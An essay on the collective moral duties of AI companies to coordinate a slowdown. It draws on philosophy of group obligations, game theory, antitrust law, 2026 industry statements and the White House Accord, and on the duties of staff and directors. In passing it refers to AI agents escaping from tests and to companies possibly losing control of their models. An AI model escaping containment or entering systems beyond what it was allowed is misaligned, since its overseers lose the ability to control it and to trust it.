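*Group Duties* (Collins 2019, reviewed in Gendreau 2020) divides all groups into combinations, coalitions and collectives. The people who happen to be walking down a street are a combination, because they have neither a common goal nor a way of making decisions together. Everyone in the world who wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions forms a coalition, because they share a goal and are willing to work together but have no procedure for deciding who does what. A collective has such a procedure, and can be as large as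 a state or as small as three friends who talk until they agree on where to have lunch.

Collins's main example is a swimmer drowning off a beach. If the people on the beach belong to a lifeguard club, the club has a duty to save him, and its procedure gives each member a task. A poor swimmer might phone the emergency services while the others go into the water. If the people are strangers to each other, Collins thinks no group has the duty. "The people on the beach must save him" then loosely means that each of them must respond to the others with a view to getting him out or forming a group that can.

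She introduced this idea in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013). When only a collective could do something important and no collective exists, individuals have collectivisation duties, which are duties to take steps towards forming one. Once the collective exists, it has the duty to act. For instance, one stranger might shout "You two, come with me", and if the others go along, they become a group that must save the swimmer. In the book she uses the broader term "coordination duties", because strangers can sometimes manage a rescue without forming a collective.

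In *Group Duties: Response to Critics*, Collins argues that, among groups, only collectives can have duties, because anything with duties must be able to make decisions for moral reasons. We can train a dog to be gentle and put a table where nobody will trip over it, but neither has any duties. Strangers on a beach can together bring about a rescue, but they have no beliefs or intentions as a group, so the group cannot decide on one. The group could acquire a procedure for making decisions, but it has no duty until then.

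Collins also says that people who share a non-moral goal, such as living comfortably while the climate warms, should each assume that the others will keep pursuing it. Each should then do whatever is best on that assumption. Once they all know that they have taken up a moral goal, each may assume that the others will do their part. So what AI companies tell one another changes what each can reasonably expect of the others.

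### Whether an unstructured group can have duties

Several philosophers think Collins is too strict. Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, imagines that one stranger starts towards the swimmer and others follow, linking arms until they form a human chain. They save him without agreeing on a procedure. Björnsson thinks that in a thin sense the group decided to save him, since a series of small decisions guided it for the right reasons. Collins would say that each person, not the group, had those reasons.

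According to Björnsson, a group has an obligation to do something if doing it is morally important and it would normally happen if every member cared as much as morality can demand. This account works well for obligations *not* to do things. For example, if the passengers on a small ferry could capsize it by all moving to one side at once, they surely have a duty not to, although none of them needs to organise anything.

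Schwenkenbecher (2020) describes a riding accident in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*. When her friend Jane fell from a horse, Schwenkenbecher and another rider, Alice, quickly divided the work of looking after Jane and the horses. On her reading of Collins, the two were only a coalition if they merely exchanged glances, but became a collective with its own duty as soon as one said, "You take care of the horses while I attend to Jane". It would be odd if a few words made so much difference. Schwenkenbecher thinks that people hold a duty jointly when each has good reason to see cooperation as the best option and to take steps towards it. Collins replies that the difference depends on whether they are committed to a common procedure, which they might carry out through gestures.

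In *Collective Duties of Beneficence*, Igneski (2020) argues that an unstructured group has a duty to prevent a harm when there is evidence that it can and its members know or should know this. In her view, the group's duty explains why each member has one. Bill Wringe, who also believes in such duties, points out that after a failed rescue people feel that "we messed up", and not only that each of them did. Sean Aas goes further in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, arguing that an unstructured group can be an agent because it can try to do something and succeed.

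Lawford-Smith (2015) objects in *What 'We'?* that giving a duty to "humanity" or "the affluent" doesn't tell individuals what to do. The same seems true of the AI industry, since every company can agree that the industry must slow down and then carry on as before.

Schwenkenbecher notes that the two sides largely agree on what the members of a group like the riders should do. They disagree about cases where cooperation is hopeless. Björnsson imagines that you, Kim and Jo could save a swimmer together, but that Kim and Jo would refuse whatever you did, and you have no way of knowing this. He thinks the three of you have a duty to save the swimmer, but that you have no duty to announce that you are willing, since it would achieve nothing. Collins thinks you do have that duty, at least if you lose nothing by it, because the others would then know that "the failure is theirs alone". A developer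 can seldom be sure that its rivals would refuse to slow down, and it loses little by saying that it would slow down if they also did. It should therefore say so even if Björnsson is right about the swimmer.

The philosopher Frank Hindriks (2019) argues in *The Duty to Join Forces* that when nobody can prevent a harm alone, each person must approach the others, persuade them to contribute, and then act together with them. If so, a bystander who says "I'll help if you will" and then waits has done only a small part of their duty.

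### Two versions of the race

Whether a promise to slow down is useful depends on what each company wants. In the first table, larger numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is for the company choosing a row.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Company races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The company does better by racing whether its rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A conditional promise does not help, because once the rival has slowed down, the company gains by breaking its word. But if racing brought a penalty of more than 1, slowing down would be better whatever the rival did.

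Now suppose that each company is frightened enough of losing control of its own models that it would prefer a joint slowdown even to winning the race:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Company races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. A company wants to slow down if it expects its rival to do the same, and will race only if it expects the rival to race. A promise to slow down if the rival does can be enough to prevent a race, because neither company gains by breaking it while the other keeps it.

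However, each company has to believe that the other will slow down. With these numbers, it should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that the rival will. If being left behind is much worse, say −2 instead of 1, it needs to be more than 80 per cent sure. That confidence is harder to reach with several rivals. Suppose there are four, each independently 90 per cent likely to keep its word, and the agreement fails if any of them cheats. The chance that all four keep their word is only about 66 per cent. Each would have to be about 95 per cent reliable for that chance to exceed 80 per cent. So even companies that all want to slow down may need some way to check on one another.

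A promise can also work in a prisoner's dilemma if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. A company that cheats gains 1 in the first round, but it loses 1 in every later round if the rival responds by racing. The threat of retaliation is weaker in AI than in most industries, because an early lead might be impossible to close. METR has found that the length of the software tasks that AI can complete by itself doubles about every four months, so an inspection that took a year to discover cheating would come far too late.

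Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the first model, the prisoner's dilemma. But people who think their own product might kill them may not prefer winning the race to a joint slowdown, so the second model may describe some companies better. The industry could well include a few companies that only need reassurance that others will slow down too, and one or two that would cheat. Enforcement would then matter mainly because of the cheats, though every company would have to accept it.

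Neither table includes the townspeople's interests. The numbers represent only what the companies want, so we can use them to explain why a company races, but not to show that it has no duty to stop.

### When doubt about rivals is an excuse

Lawford-Smith imagines that you and two friends come across a broken-down car that takes three people to push. Your friends dislike the driver and refuse to help. You have no duty to push by yourself, because the car would not move. At most, you have a conditional duty to push if they do or if they signal that they are willing.

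She contrasts this with donating mosquito nets, where every extra net does some good whatever other people give. The AI industry has both kinds of task. If a developer warns its rivals about how its agents escaped from a test, that helps even if no rival shares a warning in return. A pause is more like pushing the car. Doubt about whether rivals will do the same can therefore excuse a company from pausing alone, but not from sharing the warning.

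Even for a pause, a company's doubt that others will act only partly excuses it. Aas would still require the company, like the engineers in the waterworks example, to stand ready in case the others act. A ready developer would know which training runs it would stop, have contracts with customers and investors that let it stop them, and let outsiders confirm that it had stopped. A company that would need six months to arrange all this isn't ready, even if it sincerely says that it would join a pause.

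A company's doubts about its rivals also have to be reasonable, and it can hardly rely on them if it has never asked those rivals what they would do. Collins describes a group in which everyone wrongly believes that the others care only about the old goal. Similarly, if five AI companies would all like to slow down but each assumes that the other four would not, they will race because of a mistake they could easily correct by talking to one another.

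### What the companies said in 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, asked all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no company paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that none could be confident that the others would follow.

*When AI Builds Itself*, an essay Anthropic published on 4 June 2026, discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people. Anthropic reported that Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. It said that if other leading developers slowed down "in a verifiable manner", it expected to do so too. According to Axios, no leading developer had explicitly called for a mechanism for such a slowdown before.

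Anthropic also said that a useful pause would require several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who decides. If Anthropic stopped alone, it argued, a different company would take the lead. This reasoning fits an assurance game, in which each company prefers to stop if the others do. But Anthropic wrote "we expect that we would", which is weaker than "we will", and it left others to settle what would trigger the pause.

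OpenAI had made a different conditional promise years before in its charter, which Felstead (2025) quotes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help that project instead. Keeping this promise would end a race without a treaty or inspectors. However, OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to decide that its rival is not.

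On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion into Hugging Face, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They wanted the option of slowing down later, and Nolan stresses that they were not yet asking any company to do so.

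Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the employees' open letter at the company level, which matters more than staff signatures because those do not commit employers. OpenAI wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. It also notes that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously absent.

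Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for over two decades, thought the letter was far too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as badly as experts disagree about whether AI will destroy civilisation, somebody would close the bridge at once. Mowshowitz defends the careful wording because it let people with very different views sign, and he is probably right that a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. But the signatories agreed only that the brake should exist, and the companies would still have to agree on when to use it.

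John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added when he signed that he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the government. Bores, Gounardes and other state legislators soon called on all the leading developers to set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework immediately, with outside verification, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They thought the companies had a "moral responsibility" to do this because they had set the dangers in motion. In Collins's terms, the legislators were asking each company to carry out a collectivisation duty.

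Amodei came closer to a plan on 12 September, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* summarises his three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators continuing access to their systems, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, such as limits on the computing power used for training. Finally, other countries would join, with international inspections. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk joined his call for pacing the same day.

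Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to endorse a slowdown. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had rejected a pause a few days earlier "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Axios also quotes Alex Bores, a state legislator, who accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require.

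If Bores is right about the lobbying, OpenAI's excuse is weaker, because an audit is one way rivals could learn whether OpenAI had really slowed down. A company cannot reasonably argue that nobody can verify a pause while it opposes a way to verify one.

### Whether the law forbids an agreement

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, which protects customers from companies that act together instead of competing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of such an agreement against its harms, but condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause resembles an agreement to limit output, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

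AI developers that agree to limit competition may not be able to defend the agreement under antitrust law by arguing that it improves safety. In 1978 an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding prevented dangerous work, and the court rejected the defence. Companies that lose an antitrust case can be made to pay three times the damage they caused.

The legal risk depends on how companies coordinate. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, this is riskier but defensible.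 A formal agreement among the companies carries the most legal risk. The features that would let it work, such as commitments, inspections and penalties, are also the best evidence that an agreement exists.

Developers that coordinate to slow AI down risk being sued. On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of doing so illegally, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

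AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, who objects to letting a few companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

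These critics have a point even if the companies are sincere. The leading developers would profit from a slowdown that preserved their lead, and antitrust law also protects strangers, including customers and the founders of future rivals. An exemption that covered prices or market shares would go far beyond what the towns need.

### Whether coordination is easier than companies say

Several officials who have enforced antitrust law think the companies exaggerate the obstacle. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who says that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, says that anybody from a leading developer who brings him a concern "would get a meeting". Even Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said in September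 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk about it.

The two federal agencies also set a precedent in 2014, when they announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. By the same reasoning, developers could tell one another how their agents escaped from tests. But Mondaq points out that the 2014 policy does not settle whether developers may coordinate on release dates or the pace of development. The enforcers are therefore right about talks and warnings, but Felstead has good reason to worry about a binding pause.

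A company that is unsure whether its plan would violate antitrust law can ask the Justice Department, which tells companies through its business review process whether it would challenge a proposal. A favorable answer would not stop private lawsuits or bind state attorneys general, but it would give companies much more certainty. Fear of antitrust law is a poor excuse for lacking a plan if the developer has never submitted a specific one for review. Congress could remove most of the antitrust risk by requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring.

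The small number of companies also makes these duties easier to fulfil. Collins's coordination duties are demanding for millions of motorists who would all have to drive less, but half a dozen chief executives can meet in one room, as they did in September.

China is a much harder problem. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control. That is a fair description of Amodei's third step, which no company can take without governments. But the first step requires no foreign agreement, and according to Holland & Knight, Anthropic committed to it without waiting for the rest of the industry. The difficulty of the third step does not excuse anyone from taking the first, provided that the first is useful by itself or brings the later steps closer.

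### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceX's AI business, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of protection that each company should have:

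- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and prevent them from entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and it set no deadlines at first. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they intend to put the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee review its compliance by then.

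These measures could have prevented some of the harm described earlier. A team assigned to check OpenAI's monitoring might have connected the warnings from May with the incident of 5 July. But each company can take all four measures on its own, and they concern how well it controls its models. They don't limit how fast it builds new ones.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which is the part of the accord most relevant to a collectivisation duty. Collins's conditions for a collective include that members have a say in a common procedure and are committed to its results. Regular meetings give every company a say, but they do not yet commit any company to accept a standard that it voted against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord sets up neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing. For now, the signatories therefore look like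 a coalition rather than a collective.

Wringe would see a further weakness. On Collins's account, someone who is no longer committed to a group's procedure is no longer a member, and so loses the duties of membership. Wringe objects that a duty which disappears when one refuses to perform it "isn't much of a duty". Collins answers that the person who leaves may still have ordinary duties, including a duty to rejoin. By that reasoning, a company that left the accord might still have a duty to help create something like it.

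### Which steps discharge the duty

A collectivisation duty requires a company only to take reasonable steps towards an agreement, so a company can fulfil it even if no agreement is reached. Agreeing with every proposal is not enough to fulfil it. The test should be whether a step makes it easier for rivals to join.

Anthropic's June statement passes because it told other companies what Anthropic would do and on what condition. By Hindriks's standard the statement was only a beginning, but in September Amodei tried to persuade the other companies, and two responded. Endorsing the July letter counts for less, because a company that asks the government to develop tools has not said when it would use them and has left the next step to someone else. Leaving it to the government is reasonable for international inspections, which only governments can arrange, but not for a draft agreement that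 the companies could write themselves.

Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators is probably the most valuable step any developer has taken so far. It requires some sacrifice, carries little antitrust risk, and could let rivals check whether a developer is keeping a promise. Its value for a pause depends on what the evaluators are allowed to report. If they can confirm only that a company follows its own safety rules, rivals still won't know whether it has stopped a training run.

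Signing the accord is a partial step for the same reason. Each company could carry out the accord by hiring an auditor by 31 December, but if six auditors used six different methods, the companies would learn little about one another. If the signatories used their regular meetings to choose a common test and agreed to be bound by the result, they would be much closer to forming a collective.

The obvious next step is for two or three companies to draft a proposal that sets a specific trigger for pausing work, such as a model that can carry out a full cycle of AI research without people. The draft would also have to name who checks for the trigger and what would let work resume, and the companies would take it to Woodward's division. A pause might also harm third parties, such as patients who would wait longer for medicines that AI helps to find, so the draft should not pause more than the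 danger requires. Zuckerberg might still decline to sign, but he would be refusing a definite proposal, and the other companies would know how far they could protect people without Meta.

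## What a company's duty asks of its staff, directors and owners

If three developers agree to pause, someone at each of them has to stop the training run. A company can act for strangers only through particular people, and even those who doubt that companies have duties of their own can accept this. It is harder to say which people must act and how much they must give up.

### Duties that come with membership

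A membership duty is a duty that a person has because an organisation they belong to has a duty. Collins, in *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members*, divides it into two parts. First, members must use their roles to get the organisation to assign tasks that will probably achieve what it ought to if enough people carry them out. Then, once the organisation has assigned the tasks, members must use their roles to help carry them out.

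A company's duty can require more of its staff than their job descriptions do. Collins imagines that her university ought to sell its fossil-fuel investments. Nothing in her contract concerns investments, but she thinks she would still have some duty to push the university to sell. An engineer who tests models may likewise have no instructions about waterworks. If the company ought to warn the towns, she should ask who will do it and, if nobody will, press her manager to give someone the job.

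How much a member has to do depends on their role. A cleaner may only need to check that there is nothing for them to do, while the chief executive can create a team. Collins observes that the people with the most power over whether an organisation does its duty usually have the vaguest job descriptions. "I did my job" is therefore a poor excuse at the top of a company, where people largely decide what their jobs involve.

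Members often expect that others will not do their part. Suppose the engineer says nothing because she reasonably believes that the release committee would ignore her, but it would have listened. On Holly Lawford-Smith's view, the engineer has done her duty, which was to do her part unless she reasonably believed it would be pointless. Collins thinks the engineer has failed in her duty but has an excuse. Collins compares her to someone who lets a toddler drown because he reasonably but wrongly believes that he would drown too if he attempted a rescue. We don't blame him, but we also don't say that he did everything he ought to have done.

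Neither philosopher would blame the engineer, but their disagreement is more than verbal. Collins also thinks that when an organisation fails, its members can acquire new duties even if none of them is to blame. The engineer might have to find out why she misjudged the committee and make it easier for the next person to speak up. In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins says that citizens of powerful states can have a duty to help put right their state's past wrongs. Staff who joined a developer after it caused harm could have a similar duty.

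Collins also argues that whenever an organisation fails in a duty, at least one member has failed too. In the case of the two teams whose reports nobody connected, she would look at whoever designed the reporting system. If nobody could reasonably have designed a better one, she would say that the company was unable to connect the reports and so had no duty to connect them. Her claim is very hard to refute, because she can reclassify any apparent counterexample as a case where there was no duty. Looking for the person who could have fixed the system is still good practical advice.

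### How power in a company increases responsibility

In *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility* (2021), the legal scholar Erin Miller reaches similar practical conclusions without holding the company itself morally responsible. She imagines a car manufacturer that asks three engineers to review a cheap ignition switch. One thinks it is unsafe, one has doubts, and the senior engineer insists it is safe. They vote, the senior engineer writes a single report, and the board relies on it. Later the company triples production without reviewing the switch again, and six drivers die.

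Nobody at the company decided to sell that many dangerous cars, but Miller objects to holding only the company responsible, because a company cannot feel guilt or pressure apart from its members. But sharing the blame among all of them would be unfair to an engineer who had fought against the switch and lost her position for it.

Instead, she argues that people must take more care when they act through a group, because they can do more harm. A private tutor can ignore a one-in-ten-million chance of giving a pupil dangerous advice. If an engineer accepts the same risk for a chatbot that has a billion conversations a day, the chatbot will give dangerous advice about 100 times a day.

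Miller assigns what she calls caretaker responsibility to members with the knowledge and authority to change the group's rules. At the car company, these include the people who set up a safety review with no provision for dissenting reports or appeals. Developers have a particular difficulty because the people with the most authority may know little about a new model, while those who know it best have little authority. On Miller's view, executives would have to seek out bad news, and engineers would have to keep reporting it to them.

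She can also explain why new directors must deal with a danger their predecessors created. The new directors are often best placed to fix it, and that can be enough to give them a duty to do so, even though they are not to blame for it.

### Objecting inside and reporting outside

In September 2026, two senior Anthropic researchers publicly criticised the industry while keeping their jobs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible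 rivals.

People who object in this way give up less than those who resign, and they keep their access to the models and to the people who make decisions. But a company can put up with dissent for years without changing anything.

People who build AI also have less support than members of older professions. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) discusses "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that each can blame the others. Drawing on existing studies, it argues that AI developers do feel responsible for more than their assigned roles, but lack a strong community to examine their choices. A doctor who thinks her hospital's orders are dangerous can appeal to the standards of her profession, while an AI engineer mostly has to rely on her own judgement and her manager's.

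Suppose the engineer's manager tells her not to warn the towns, and she considers phoning them herself. For Collins, people must be able to carry out a membership duty by using their role, so phoning the towns against orders would probably not be a membership duty. But the engineer also has the ordinary duty of rescue, which she had before she took the job.

The American philosopher Richard De George proposed an influential test for whistleblowing. Employees may go public if the company threatens serious harm and they have told their superior and tried every channel inside the company. They *must* go public only if they also have evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think publicity will prevent the harm. The test is sensible when a company has months to reconsider, but too slow if an attack may come within a week. A private call to the towns also does the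 company much less damage than a story in the press.

The law protects her only in part. A 2025 California law bars large developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger internally or to the authorities. But the danger must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the law would probably not protect her for calling the towns.

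### Organising

A company can replace one engineer fairly easily, but not a whole team. Suppose 40 people know how to run a developer's training system, and running it takes at least 30 of them. If one refuses to work on a dangerous model, training continues, but if 11 refuse, it stops. An engineer who would refuse only if ten others did has a reason to find out who else would. This is a collectivisation duty among staff, meaning a duty to organise so that they can act together, and the employees' open letter in July was a small step towards carrying it out.

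Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, make a much more ambitious argument for worker movements. They want a lasting international ban on research into advanced AI, and they think that people who lose their jobs to automation could win it. Companies can dismiss an accident as a fixable glitch, and there may be no serious accident before it is too late, but rapid job losses could unite workers in many countries. They therefore suggest that people who want a ban might, in the short run, oppose policies that soften the effects of automation, because workers "need to feel the pain".

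They admit that this strategy is ethically dubious, could produce an authoritarian backlash, and might fail if the public found out about it. A developer's staff have a further reason to reject it, since they can hardly fulfil a duty to protect strangers by letting those strangers suffer in order to rouse them. Staff also differ greatly from displaced workers, because they can slow a company down directly and many of them profit from its growth.

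Employees can also organise against directors whose job is to put the public first. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, whose directors had no duty to increase profits, dismissed Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he was back within five days, after a campaign by Microsoft, other investors, and employees who held valuable equity.

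### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models, left both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. When he resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (The Times of Israel, 2026). Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants to show that independent checks are possible.

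In October, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asked others to follow. He thinks that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also warns against motivated reasoning. For years he played down the dangers of his own research because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. (He has an interest in the matter too, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and he hopes that some of those who leave will join efforts like it.)

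Good safety work might backfire by letting a company release more models. Suppose every new model has ten dangerous flaws. A careful researcher finds eight of them, while her replacement would find six. If the company releases one model whether or not she stays, two flaws get through with her there, instead of four. But if her work lets the company release three models in the same time, six flaws get through.

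The case for staying starts from the same example, because in many jobs one person's departure will not change the number of releases. Benton describes the fear that when conscientious people stop, less conscientious people take their place. If everyone who worries about strangers leaves, the remaining staff will worry less, and nobody will object when the release committee meets. Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

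People who stay can also keep influencing the company from inside. Someone who resigns may get the public's attention once, but an insider can object to every release. Outsiders take Hubinger's warnings seriously partly because he still works there. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports his view that the company is "trying its best". If he is right, good arguments may still change what it does. Some staff also have families or visas that depend on the job, so they can complain that a duty demands too much of them, even if a company cannot.

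However, the argument about replacements can justify almost anything. Coxon says that Anthropic's staff believe they must build the technology themselves because no one else will act responsibly. Staff at each rival company could reason the same way, and all the companies would keep racing.

Whether someone should stay at the company depends largely on what they do there. Someone who makes models more powerful contributes directly to the danger and, like the getaway driver, cannot excuse this just by saying that somebody else would do it. Someone who tests safeguards or can delay a release has a much better reason to stay. But Coxon also describes colleagues who have accepted the race and simply get on with their work. Staying protects strangers only if people use the influence they stayed to keep, so it would help them to decide in advance what would make them leave.

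### Spending shareholders' money on strangers

Directors have more power than staff, but the money they control belongs to the company, and shareholders expect a return on it. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives are employees of a company's owners. In his view, executives who spend the company's money on social causes are in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to use the proceeds, although nobody elected them to do either. Some writers go further and call corporate generosity a form of theft.

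Friedman said that executives pursuing profit must keep to the law and to ethical custom, and ethical custom surely includes telling people that their water is in danger. His objection is therefore stronger against donations than against warnings.

Mejia (2020), in *Which Duties of Beneficence Should Agents Discharge on Behalf of Principals?*, accepts for the sake of argument that managers act on behalf of shareholders. But a person who acts through someone else is still acting, so shareholders may not have a manager do anything that would be wrong for the shareholders to do themselves. Mejia concludes that managers should ask what *moral* shareholders would want.

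Whether managers must carry out shareholders' moral duties for them depends on how much freedom those duties leave. People may choose which charities to support, when to give, and how much. Moral shareholders may well prefer to make these choices themselves, so managers are not required to give to charity for them. A rescue leaves less freedom when the victims face grave harm, the sacrifice is small, and only the company can help. Mejia imagines a multinational that is the only organisation able to supply blood after an earthquake. Its shareholders cannot deliver the blood themselves, so if they have a duty to help, the manager must carry it out for them.

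Suppose a developer has 10 billion shares and spends $10 million repairing the waterworks' software. Someone with 1,000 shares loses a dollar. No shareholder could repair the software with that dollar, but the shareholders can do it together through the company.

Mejia thinks managers have some choice about whether to act on a particular occasion when other organisations could also help, or when the cost is higher. He puts Merck's decision to make and distribute its river blindness drug in this category, at least if a company has a strict duty only when it is uniquely placed to help. Managers can ask shareholders to approve general guidelines, but large companies have too many shareholders to agree on much. Managers who instead try to imagine what shareholders want may assume that shareholders are like them.

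A year-long pause in training could cost a developer far more than $10 million, so the argument from easy rescue would not require one. But if continuing to train would seriously endanger strangers, pausing is a way to avoid harming them. Shareholders may not endanger people for profit, so they have no valid complaint against a manager who refuses to do it for them.

American law gives directors more freedom than Friedman's objection suggests. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal interest. Rhee (*Crisis, rescue, and corporate social responsibility under American corporate law*, 2010) argues that established doctrines can protect a board that helps the public in a crisis. The legal scholar Rebecca Wolitz thinks the rule would probably also protect a drug company's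 decision to provide medicines to people who cannot afford them, although injury law is unlikely to require it.

The protection has limits. In 2010, a Delaware court held that the directors of the website Craigslist could not run a for-profit company with the stated aim of not maximising its value for shareholders. The rule removes an excuse for not helping strangers, but it doesn't give anybody a reason to help them, because it also protects directors who decide to do nothing.

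A public benefit corporation, the legal form of both Anthropic and OpenAI's business, has even less excuse to neglect third parties for its shareholders' sake. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom the company materially affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic warned investors in its flotation filing that its decisions "may conflict" with the company's financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. People who bought shares after that warning can hardly accuse the company of stealing from them when it protects strangers.

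### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has had public shareholders since it floated in November 2026, but they control very little. A Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove most of the directors. On other matters put to shareholders, a single share belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1 per cent of the votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so four of them can outvote all the public shareholders together.

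OpenAI has not yet gone public. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled its business since October 2025. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the campaigner Catherine Bracy (2026) points out that a special share would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold its whole 26 per cent stake.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
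| Who controls most board seats | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The OpenAI Foundation |
| What that body gains from profits | Nothing | The return on a 26% stake |
| Do the same people run both? | Anthropic describes the trustees as independent | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board |
| Who else has power | The founders, with 50.1% of other votes | Investors, including Microsoft with about 27% in 2025 |

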